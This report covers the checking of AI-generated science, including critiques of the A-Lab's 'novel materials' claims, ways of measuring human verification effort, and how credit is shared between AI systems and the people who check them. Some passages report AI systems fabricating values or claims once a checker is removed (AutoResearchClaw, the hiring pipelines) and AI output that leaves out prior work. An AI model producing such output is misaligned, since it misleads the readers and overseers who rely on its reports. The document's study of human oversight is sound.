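*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in Mg₃NiO₄, which the A-Lab team had counted as a success. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites. That ordering would produce a peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none.

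The size of the crystal's repeating cube also points to a solid solution. The cube's edge is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. A random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom would have an edge of that length. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

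Other cases are harder because ordering barely changes the X-ray diffraction pattern. Electrons scatter X-rays, so elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them similarly. Di Gianluca and colleagues could not tell whether iron and cobalt, which differ by one electron, were ordered in two of their samples. Ordering would have added peaks with at most 0.04 percent of the intensity of the strongest peak. The researchers classified both samples as disordered but acknowledged that either could be the predicted compound.

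### GNoME's millions of predictions

Google DeepMind's GNoME, a machine-learning system for finding stable crystals, produced the best-known set of AI-predicted materials. In 2023 DeepMind reported up to 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 remained stable when compared with one another. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in inorganic chemistry, reports that laboratories had made only several hundred AI-predicted structures by the time it was published.

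The few hundred matches out of millions of predictions don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the other materials, as with MIT's antibiotic designs. A match also doesn't show that the prediction helped anyone, since a laboratory may have made the compound without knowing about the prediction. Still, DeepMind had trained GNoME on compounds known as of 2021, and other researchers later reported some of the ones it predicted. Leeman and colleagues accept that such matches with later discoveries are a success for the predictions.

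The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were new, credible and useful all at once, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). This is a harder test than stability, because a stable compound can still have no use. The predictions may still be correct, but their number, 2.2 million, is a poor measure of discovery.

Leeman and colleagues looked at only a small part of GNoME's database, but they noticed ordered versions of known disordered compounds there too. They also point out that DeepMind's GNoME paper does not mention this kind of disorder.

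### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Researchers built the A-Lab to test predictions faster than people can. Its software chooses ingredients and temperatures by analogy with published recipes. Robots mix and heat the powders and measure the X-ray pattern of each product. Two machine-learning models identify the compounds in the sample, and another program fits the pattern automatically. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, the software can propose another recipe.

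Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71 percent) in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated structures, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's predictions. As far as the team knew, 52 of the 58 had no previously reported synthesis.

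Posts on X by Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, first drew wide attention to the critique, according to *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026). Palgrave and six colleagues, including Leeman, then examined the 43 compounds that the A-Lab team had classified as full or partial successes, two of which had needed extra work by hand.

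Of the 36 full successes, 18 had fits too poor to show what was in the sample. For 24, the data gave no evidence of the predicted ordering, and chemists already knew a disordered version. For eight, the A-Lab team's structure file did not match the prediction, often because it contained a disordered structure. Three were already in the main database of known crystals. Many compounds had more than one of these problems, and only one of the 36 had none.

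Five of the 36 are relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment ancient Egyptians used in several variants, some containing tin. Chemists described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 predicted compounds, or 5 percent. Other researchers had already reported all three, so the A-Lab had made no new materials.

### Why the automated identification failed

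The program that fitted the patterns was trained to minimize a single number, the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns, in a few steps. According to the A-Lab's supplementary information, its training data consisted of eight patterns from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. The team then tested it on three mixtures of two simple compounds. This was narrow preparation for the A-Lab's targets, which together contained 33 elements.

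The main problem is that a measure of overall mismatch doesn't account for what each peak means, and more training would not have fixed that. The absence of a small peak can rule out the predicted ordering while barely changing the score. Another peak of the same size may come from a harmless impurity. An expert knows which peak would show whether the material has the predicted ordering, and looks for it.

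The software also tested too few alternatives. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's fit left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients. They argue that anyone claiming a new compound must show that it explains the data better than known compounds do.

People also made some of the mistakes. When a predicted structure fitted badly and the A-Lab's researchers suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version instead. This was reasonable, but they should then have checked whether that version was already known. The paper still passed peer review.

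The robots, by contrast, were fairly dependable. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, the error rate averaged about 3.9 percent. An error pauses the task until a person steps in, but the other stations can keep working.

### The work of rechecking

Leeman and colleagues had to extract numerical data from the graphs in the A-Lab paper's supplement. Their software could not pick out the green dots marking the measurements, so they reconstructed each measured curve by adding the A-Lab's calculated curve to the plotted difference between the two. They then searched for known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients and used these compounds to refit some of the curves.

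Experts could not answer some questions from the existing data. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal the predicted ordering lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10 degrees, so checking for the ordering would have required a new measurement.

The journal received the critique about nine weeks after *Nature* published the A-Lab paper, which described 17 days of experiments. That gap supports the seven critics' warning that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to analyze its samples, although it doesn't show how many hours the critics spent.

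Da Silva and colleagues worry that scientists who train in automated laboratories will never acquire the hands-on skills to notice such mistakes. Their worry is plausible because Leeman and colleagues relied on knowing which compounds tend to form and which arrangements of atoms are rare.

In 2025, MIT disavowed a 2024 paper on how AI changes the way materials scientists spend their time, saying that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had claimed in the paper that an AI tool shifted the scientists' work from coming up with ideas to judging candidates. That shift may be real, but the withdrawn paper is not evidence for it, and its figures are unreliable even as a rough guide.

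### What the correction changed

The A-Lab team first replied that the system could quickly show that a substance can be made, before human chemists take over and study it in detail. Leeman and colleagues answered that in at least 40 of the 43 cases, the data did not show even that the substance could be made.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they refitted the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the software's 40 successes. They could not settle the other four from X-ray data alone. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new fits.

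The team also removed the word "novel" from the title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The corrected article states that partly disordered versions of a target count as successes. Its supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a related compound for 38 of the 42 targets not classed as failures.

| Definition of success | Result | Rate |
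|---|---|---|
| Original claim: the A-Lab made a novel compound | 41 of 58 | 71% |
| Correction: it made the target, ordered or partly disordered | 36 of 57 | 63% |
| Leeman and colleagues: it made the predicted compound | 3 of 58 | 5% |
| Leeman and colleagues: the compound was new to science | 0 of 58 | 0% |

Much of the gap between 63 percent and 5 percent comes from the treatment of disorder. The 63 percent figure is useful for judging whether a robot can make a chosen compound from a recipe that software devised. It is of little use for estimating how many new materials such a laboratory would discover, and the original announcement was about discovery.

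Some of the disagreement is about the data. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the 36 fits meaningless, while the A-Lab team says that its new fits work only if they include the target. The team had the original measurements and Leeman and colleagues had only graphs, so the correction is probably the better evidence on whether the targets were present. But a sample that contains the target isn't necessarily pure, and the corrected article acknowledges that many samples contain prominent byproducts.

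### New tests in 2026

Di Gianluca and colleagues, most of them physicists at the University of Florida, chose 34 compounds that at least one of three large databases of calculated structures lists as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and held some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Because the compounds came from these databases, the results do not measure any particular AI model's accuracy. But many AI predictions have to pass the same kind of stability calculation, which leaves out disorder.

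| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| An ordered compound that nobody had reported | 3 |
| An ordered compound that was new only in part | 2 |
| An ordered compound already in the literature | 3 |
| A disordered version of the predicted compound | 10 |
| Another solid solution | 1 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Products that the team could not fully identify | 4 |

By the strictest definition, the yield was 3 of 34, or 9 percent. If every ordered compound counts, it was 8 of 34, or 24 percent, though two of the eight had a different arrangement from the one the calculations favored.

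The novelty check was difficult here too. The team had tried to exclude known compounds before starting, relying mainly on the databases' labels. A later, more thorough search found earlier reports of four of the eight, including a 1974 paper that listed one composition without its structure. The Materials Project had labeled one of the known compounds "theoretical".

Quick computer checks before synthesis could save much of this work. Di Gianluca and colleagues used an existing AI model to estimate from each formula how likely the compound was to be disordered. They also calculated whether the predicted structures would hold together when their atoms vibrate. Eleven targets had a low risk of disorder, passed the vibration test and were stable according to one database. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the team found this pattern in the same 34 results, so the checks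 will probably do less well on new compounds.

Success rates also vary greatly with the choice of targets, so an average across projects would not help anyone plan the next one. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a project by Gautier and colleagues that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all within one well-understood chemical family. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none.

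Some experimenters now check more carefully than the A-Lab team did in 2023. Di Gianluca and colleagues published their failures along with the data and the fits. Their software tries a disordered version of every ordered structure, the comparison Leeman and colleagues had asked for. Anthropic's Claude ran fits and searched the literature for them, but they checked its output and made the final decisions.

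Novelty remains a problem, however. A generative AI model proposed the compound TaCr₂O₆, but chemists had already made its disordered form in 1971. In another project, Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 targets from a database, but 6 of those 7 were apparently already known.

It is less clear whether autonomous laboratories have become better at identifying what they make. In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues still described the A-Lab's experiment as the largest test of database predictions, and they made their own samples by hand. People also did the laboratory work for *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), which used synthesis plans from both people and language models. The paper credits six people with making the materials and measuring powder patterns. A seventh used single-crystal diffraction, which Leeman and colleagues consider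 much more accurate for working out a new structure.

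## How can verification effort be measured?

Research teams seldom time the people who check AI results. Several methods could measure this work, but each captures a different part of it. Counts at each stage show how many candidates people handled, time logs can show how long they took, and experiments that remove the human checkers show what the checking achieved. For a large release, the easiest way to estimate the total effort is probably to time experts while they check a random sample.

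### Counting candidates and corrections

Counts are the easiest figures to collect, and most projects that publish anything about checking publish these. Turning them into hours requires one more number for each stage:

total time = *n*₁*t*₁ + *n*₂*t*₂ + …

Here *n* is the number of candidates that people check at a stage and *t* is the average time they spend on each. Teams often publish *n* but not *t*.

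The time each check takes can matter more than the number of checks. In the Aletheia project, people read 212 responses quickly and then studied 27 closely, but the times are missing, so we can't tell from the counts which stage took more work. If a quick reading took 20 minutes and a close one took an eight-hour day, the first stage took about 71 hours and the second 216. If a close reading took only two hours, the second stage took 54 hours, less than the first.

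Counts are more useful when graders record why a candidate failed. In the second round of First Proof, referees who asked for revisions had to specify whether the problem was a mathematical mistake or inadequate citation, according to Harvard FAS. Separating the two is useful because they take different skills to find.

Another option is to count the times a person changed the course of the work. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a "correction ledger" for research done in conversation with an AI. Someone goes through the record and counts the messages that changed the next technical step, the scope of the project or the conditions for accepting a result. The ledger also counts the AI's corrections of the human. It captures steering, which a count of candidates misses, but it gives a five-second remark the same weight as an objection that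 took two weeks of reading.

A ledger also needs a complete record. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study of AI agents analyzing the light of stars, does not fully count human interventions or measure the authors' effort. Its account of the workflow comes from a summary that the coordinating AI agent wrote afterward.

### The AdaBoost log

One of the most detailed time logs comes from a mathematical result about AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into an accurate classifier. At each step, AdaBoost picks a rule and gives more weight to the training examples that rule got wrong. Researchers asked in 2012 whether the weights always approach a repeating cycle when AdaBoost picks the best available rule at every step. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, showed that they do not, using a set of 2,500 examples on which the weights never approach such a cycle.

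OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced most of the technical arguments, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 criticized them and suggested new directions. Wang's log covers the GPT-5.4 Pro conversations.

| Activity | Prompts | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 45 | 18 h 53 min |
| Construction and refinement | 67 | 32 h 41 min |
| Verification | 21 | 12 h 30 min |

The 12.5 hours this table shows for checking, about a fifth of the total, measure how long the model took to respond, not how long Wang spent checking. GPT-5.4 Pro took about 36 minutes on average to answer a verification prompt, and Wang could spend that time on another conversation or away from the computer. The log also doesn't include the time Wang spent reading the answers.

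The models and people arrived at the construction in roughly two weeks, and verifying it then took more than a month. Checking took at least two-thirds of the calendar time but only a fifth of the logged machine time. Neither figure measures the hours of human work, which Wang did not record, so the month of checking could have meant occasional evenings or full days.

The review took longer than finding the solution, which Wang attributes mainly to gaps and ambiguities in the model's explanations. Wang also found the review "extremely tedious" because the argument is long, intricate and closely tied to a checking program. That program checks 16 finite statements in exact arithmetic. A second program repeats some of these checks, but it shares some code with the first and follows the same specification, so both would miss a mistake in the specification. A person still has to compare each of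 the 16 statements with the step of the proof that uses it.

The amount of checking also depended on which draft people checked. The first version of the counterexample needed 10³⁰ training examples. Later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced this to 2,500 and halved the number of regions that the proof had to examine. The later version would have been easier to check, so the hours logged on an early draft may be more than the same result would take to check a few months later.

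For a more useful log, each person would start a timer when they begin checking and pause it while they wait for a model. They would label each session as a correctness, fidelity, novelty or significance check, and record the model's running time separately. The log would still omit thinking done outside these sessions, such as when a mathematician notices a gap in the proof while out for a walk.

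### What people feel and what the clock shows

Surveys can reach many more people than logs can, and they are one of the few ways to learn about work that is too scattered to log. In 2026, for example, Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists how much time AI saved them. But people can badly misjudge how long their own work takes, as a randomized trial of software developers showed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude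 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

In the trial, tasks took 19 percent longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had done so by 20 percent. A survey of these developers would therefore have shown a sizable reduction in time when the work had actually slowed down.

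The recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing AI output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9 percent of their time. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code.

Reviewing can explain only part of the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, and reviewing takes up 9 percent of the longer time, then reviewing adds about 11 minutes. Without it, the task would still take about 108 minutes, so a study that measured only reviewing would miss the rest of the added time.

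METR's later results reflect improvements in the tools. It started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished about 18 percent faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

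METR thought that these figures probably understated the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. AI would presumably have helped a lot with those tasks. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Both problems get worse as AI improves, and agents have improved greatly since these trials.

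A similar trial in science could randomly assign AI-written proofs to referees with and without an AI assistant, and time how long the referees take. Screen recordings would work for reading manuscripts and searching the literature, but they would show little of the thinking done with pen and paper and almost none of a biologist's work at a laboratory bench.

### Taking the human checkpoints away

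Researchers can run the same AI system with and without human checkpoints and compare the number of bad results. This measures whether the checking helped, which a time log does not.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human approval of AI-written social science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played several roles in a team of agents that chose a question, analyzed one of four datasets and drafted a paper. In 100 runs, the agents had to stop at three gates for a person to select the research question, review the method for telling cause from correlation, and decide whether to publish. In another 100 runs, the agents continued without human approval. Three experts graded the results without knowing which runs had gates, and found critical failures in 72 percent of the runs without gates and 16 percent of the runs with them.

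The runs with gates also used fixed computer code to prepare the data and calculate the estimates, whereas in the other runs the model wrote its own code for both jobs. The fall from 72 to 16 percent therefore reflects both human checking and more reliable software.

Zhu and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment with 80 runs on two of the datasets.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
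|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

Adding up the columns gives 13 failures in 40 runs with gates and 21 in 40 without, a difference of 20 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the gates probably helped, but the data do not quite rule out that they had no effect. Adding up the rows gives a difference of 30 points for the fixed code, with an interval from about 9 to 51, so the software may have contributed more than the people did.

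The way the experiment counts failures also favors the gates. A run counted as a failure only if a seriously flawed result went forward, and at the last gate the person could refuse to publish. With both gates and fixed code, 35 percent of the runs in the main experiment still lacked a credible method for establishing cause, more than twice the 16 percent that counted as failures. Presumably the person stopped many of these, which protects readers from bad papers but doesn't add to the number of usable studies. The share of runs with a credible method, which rose from 31 to 65 percent, is a better guide to how many usable studies to expect.

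The benefit was largest on the least familiar data, a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88 to 16 percent. This would be expected if a model needs more supervision on material it has rarely seen, but with 25 runs in each group the evidence is only suggestive. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the person spent at each gate, so nobody can calculate how many failures an hour of checking prevented.

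The clearest result for a human checkpoint tested on its own comes from hiring. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), a reviewer corrected invented claims about candidates in AI-written material. Before the review, 58 of 60 outputs contained at least one fabrication, and 45 did afterward. The average number of fabrications per output fell much further, by 59 percent. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the subtler errors, such as a dropped qualifier. One output that had been free of fabrications contained one after the review. The study is limited evidence of how scientists would perform, but it shows why a project should report both how many errors reviewers catch and how many outputs are free of them after review.

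Removing a checker can make a system's results look better. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system that normally compares the numbers in its papers with a record of measurements. With this check turned off, accepted papers rose from three in ten to five in ten, but people who inspected the five found that three contained values that appeared in no measurement record. An experiment that removes a checker therefore needs someone outside the system to judge the results.

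Planting known errors avoids part of this problem, because the researchers know in advance what the checkers should find. *IRIS* (2026) describes such a test for a system that studies how materials change from one crystal structure to another. The researchers insert faults into the workflow and run it with all its checks, with none, and with each check removed in turn. They record which check catches each fault, whether a fixed rule, an AI agent or a person resolves it, and how many compute-intensive simulations the system would have started before anyone noticed. In a separate test, they take 53 cases that failed a check and try every answer a person could have given, which produces 208 versions of what happens next. This shows how much each human decision matters, as well as how many there are. However, how realistic the planted faults are depends on the people who invent them, and the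 mistakes nobody thought of are the most likely to get through.

### Counting lines and definitions

One way to estimate verification effort is to measure how much there is to read, which doesn't require timing anyone. Kallel and El Louadi did this by counting the lines and definitions in OpenAI's August proofs. They acknowledge that file size is a rough guide to reading effort and that their count weights easy and hard definitions equally. They suggest counting smaller units of text and grading each definition by how many others it builds on.

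Size is most useful for comparing two versions of the same work. Halving the number of regions in the AdaBoost proof almost certainly made it easier to check. Comparisons between different results are much less reliable. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, while the dispute over OpenAI's 223-line statement on Connes's conjecture lasted weeks. Size also doesn't affect the novelty check, which depends on how much earlier literature there is and how hard it is to search.

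To convert size into hours, researchers would have to time several experts as they check statements of different lengths and see how well length predicts the time. They might find that the number of unfamiliar definitions predicts the time better.

### Auditing a random sample

When a release is too big for anyone to read in full, experts can check a random sample to estimate roughly how many errors the whole contains. Timing those checks gives an estimate of how long it would take to check everything.

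OpenAI's October release would suit this approach. It contained 719 manuscripts after the three withdrawals that Retraction Watch reported, and about 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. If that share also holds for manuscripts, people need to check the proofs in roughly 417 of them. Suppose an auditor picks 100 of these at random, and specialists find serious errors in five.

The estimated error rate is 5 percent, or about 21 flawed manuscripts among the 417. Because the specialists checked only 100 manuscripts, the exact 95 percent interval is wide, running from 1.6 to 11.3 percent, or about 7 to 47 manuscripts. It would be slightly narrower if it accounted for the sample covering nearly a quarter of the total. Even if the specialists had found no serious errors, the auditor could say only that the rate was probably below 3 percent.

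Suppose the specialists also timed themselves and averaged six hours per manuscript, with a standard deviation of eight hours because a few were very hard. Checking all 417 would take about 417 × 6 ≈ 2,500 hours. The standard error of the average is 8 / √100 = 0.8 hours, so the 95 percent margin on the total is about 1.96 × 0.8 × 417 ≈ 650 hours. Auditing the 100 manuscripts would take 600 hours, and the estimated time for the full job would be between 1,850 and 3,150 hours.

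These intervals could be too narrow for several reasons. One is that errors cluster, because manuscripts in the same group often rely on one another. For example, a single sign error caused all three October withdrawals. It would be safer to select whole groups at random, check every manuscript in each, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between groups.

Specialists will also give up on some manuscripts, probably the hardest ones, and an auditor should not replace those with easier ones. If the specialists could not reach a verdict on ten of the 100 manuscripts and found errors in five of the rest, the sample's error rate could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, even before allowing for chance. Specialists will also miss some errors. If they catch four out of five, a measured rate of 5 percent means a true rate of about 6 percent.

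The sample has to be random. The audit of Kosmos covered 102 statements, but they came from three reports that its developers had considered representative. Eigner and colleagues suggest sending people first to claims where software tools give different results or where a sentence has two possible meanings. This is a sensible way to find errors quickly, but the error rate among those claims would probably be much higher than in the release as a whole. They also point out that this method won't flag a claim that every tool misreads in the same way. A random sample would include some of those claims.

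### A reporting form

Many of these problems would shrink if projects published a few basic figures with their results. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit suggested something similar in *A Modest Proposal*, after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. He wants mathematicians to adopt the standards of experimental science and explain exactly how they used AI agents to get a result. One reader objected that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration. That is a fair point about correctness, but a proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or how many hours the checking took, so only the people who produced it can supply those figures.

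A short form with six entries would cover most of what outsiders need:

1. how many problems the AI attempted;
2. how many attempts people or software abandoned or rejected, with non-answers separate from wrong answers;
3. how the project chose the problems and the results to publish;
4. the total computing used, including failures;
5. the hours that people spent on each of the four checks, including time spent on candidates they rejected;
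6. who did the checking, what expertise they had and whether they worked for the developer.

Three proposals from 2026 cover parts of this list. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out of a conference at Leiden University and was published in June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and it has more than 2,600 signatories. The second proposal is from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. They formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, and they work independently and without pay. On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release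 such results, received over 600 replies, and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) eight days after the announcement. Kallel and El Louadi made the third proposal in their study of the August proofs.

| Entry on the form | Leiden Declaration | AGMAI's steps for initial release | Kallel and El Louadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | No | Partly, for releases with many results | Yes |
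| Attempts abandoned or rejected | No | Number of comparable problems that the models failed to solve | Number of problems abandoned |
| Selection rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total computing | A general section on computing resources | Time and cost for each released result | Total spending, including failures |
| Hours by type of check | No | No | Only formalization and review of formal statements |
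| Who checked | No, but human authors stay responsible | No | Who reviewed the statements, and their qualifications |

The Leiden Declaration is mainly about values and responsibility, and its disclosure section is for mathematicians who use AI in their own papers. The disclosures would show readers which tools an author had used, but not how often those tools had failed.

AGMAI goes much further on failures. When a company releases many results at once, the group wants it to explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve. The qualification makes sense because readers learn little about the solved problems from a failure on a much harder one. But a company could also use it to leave out failures by classing those problems as harder. A count of every problem attempted would be more difficult to manipulate, and the company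 could add its estimates of difficulty. OpenAI published such a total with its October release.

The cost of each released result, like the $2,000 that OpenAI reported in August, excludes failed attempts. Kallel and El Louadi's proposal includes them. It is also the only one of the three that covers human hours, though only those spent writing the formal version and reviewing its statements. That suits a release with Lean proofs, but it would have missed the longest task in the Aletheia project, searching the literature for earlier solutions, and it would not cover experiments in biology or materials science.

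A careful researcher can already fill in most of the form. Wang's AdaBoost paper supplies every entry except the fifth, the hours that people spent on each check. Wang attempted one problem, taken from a public collection of open questions. The log covers 133 prompts, including the failed attempts, and 64 hours of model time. At OpenAI's public prices, the model's output would have cost about $1,250, excluding Claude and the later models. The acknowledgments name three researchers who gave feedback.

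## How much of the credit belongs to the people who checked?

The checkers' share of the credit depends on whether credit means causing a result, bearing its cost or answering for its mistakes. In a simple hypothetical project, the same experts can account for 62 percent of the results and 86 percent of the cost, and carry all the responsibility for errors. In real projects, the checkers' contribution to the outcome has ranged from minor, for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to decisive, in Google DeepMind's Erdős project.

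### Three meanings of credit

A checker's *causal contribution* is the difference their checking made to the outcome. The *share of the cost* is the part of a project's spending, including the value of people's time, that went on checking. *Responsibility for errors* falls on whoever has to correct or withdraw the work when someone finds a mistake.

How much a checker changes the outcome, how much work they do and how much responsibility they bear can be completely unrelated. Suppose a librarian spends ten minutes finding a 1974 paper that already contains a theorem presented as new. The search changes the outcome, but the librarian has no duty to fix the manuscript. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) similarly points out that people who build the infrastructure behind a theorem can deserve credit without being responsible for how the paper explains it.

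No single percentage can cover cause, cost and responsibility, partly because responsibility does not divide. Shares of cause or cost add up to 100 percent, but the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, requires every author to take full responsibility for the whole paper, according to the rules reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

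### Splitting results that need both sides

Suppose a group of experts would get three results in a year without AI and 13 with it. The AI alone would get none accepted, because nobody would check its output.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, is a standard way to divide such a total. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

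| Who joins first | Experts add | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 10 |
| AI | 13 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 5 |

The experts get credit for 8 of the 13 results, or 62 percent. In effect, they get full credit for the three results they could have produced alone and half the credit for the other ten, because neither side could have produced those without the other.

The split of credit changes if machines take over some of the checking. If an automatic checker let the AI get four accepted results by itself, the joint total would still be 13, but the AI's average would rise to 7 and the experts' would fall to 6.

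These inputs are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about them. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one. If the calculation assumes that they would have looked, they get all the credit and the AI gets none, which seems wrong for a conjecture that had stood for 80 years. If it assumes that they would never have spent that time without the AI's claim, each side gets half.

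### Scarce checkers get a bigger share

Suppose one AI and two equally good checkers work on a single result. Producing it requires the AI and at least one checker.

The three parties can join in six orders. In four of them, the AI joins after at least one checker and so completes the result. Each checker completes it in only one order, when the AI joins first and that checker joins second. The AI therefore gets 2/3 of the credit and each checker gets 1/6.

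With one checker, the AI and the checker would get half the credit each. Adding a second checker would cut the checkers' combined share to a third, even if the second person did no checking. Ten interchangeable checkers would share one-eleventh. Likewise, if two interchangeable AI systems depended on a single qualified checker, the checker would get two-thirds.

Some specialists are close to that position. Kallel and El Louadi note that very few people know both von Neumann algebras and Lean well enough to judge OpenAI's formal statement on Connes's conjecture. Generating more proofs does not increase the number of people who can do this.

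The Shapley value thus measures how hard someone would be to replace, which is useful for deciding whom to recruit. It is a poor guide to authorship because it gives the checker who did nothing as much credit as the one who read the proof.

### What the checking cost

Cost shares are easier to calculate if a project keeps records. Suppose the project with 13 results spent $5,000 on computing, and its experts spent 300 hours checking at $100 an hour. Checking would then account for $30,000 of the $35,000 total, or 86 percent.

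That share can change a lot even when the results stay the same. If failed runs used another $25,000 of computing, the checkers' share would fall to 50 percent. If the checkers instead worked half as fast, with no extra computing, their share would rise to 92 percent, so the method gives more credit for slower checking. Cheaper computing also raises their share, even if they do nothing differently.

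OpenAI reported roughly $2,000 of computing for its ten August results. Two hours of checking per result, at $100 an hour, would cost about the same. But the computing figure leaves out failed attempts, people's time and the cost of training the model. A cost share based on it would overstate the checkers' part if the missing computing was expensive, and understate it if the missing hours of human work were.

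### Why the calculations leave out earlier authors

Neither method gives any credit to the mathematicians whose published ideas the AI used. Their papers are available to everyone before the first party joins, so the Shapley value credits whoever uses those ideas. A cost share omits them because reading an old paper costs almost nothing.

The Shapley value can include earlier authors as a third party. If neither the experts nor the AI could have produced anything without the earlier work, the experts and the earlier authors each get about 4.8 of the 13 results, and the AI gets 3.3. This split better reflects where the ideas came from, but there may be thousands of earlier authors, and nobody knows how to divide 4.8 results among them.

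Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) points out that researchers cite the people whose work they rely on rather than making them co-authors. So when an AI-written paper leaves out a citation, the earlier author may get no credit.

### The complaint about OpenAI's August results

OpenAI first presented its ten August results as answers to problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, mathematicians objected that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

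One of the two results limits how densely equal balls can fill a space with a very large number of dimensions. OpenAI's paper presented as its first new idea a step that applies a tool called the Mellin transform to the functions used in such limits. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had used the same step in a 2016 paper. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, reports that a web search for the obvious terms had returned the 2016 paper as its first hit, but that an hour later OpenAI's document ranked above it.

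Miller was "deeply impressed" by the main result but told Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately disregarding other people's work. The evidence that a citation was missing is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI omitted it on purpose. In the essay, Miller considers the possibilities that OpenAI was careless or that its model can't trace ideas it absorbed in training, and hopes for the more innocent explanation. Either way, a few minutes spent checking for novelty would probably have turned up the paper.

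In the other result, OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not sofic, meaning that it can't be approximated in a particular way by simpler groups. The key step built on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he criticized the publicity for leaving them out.

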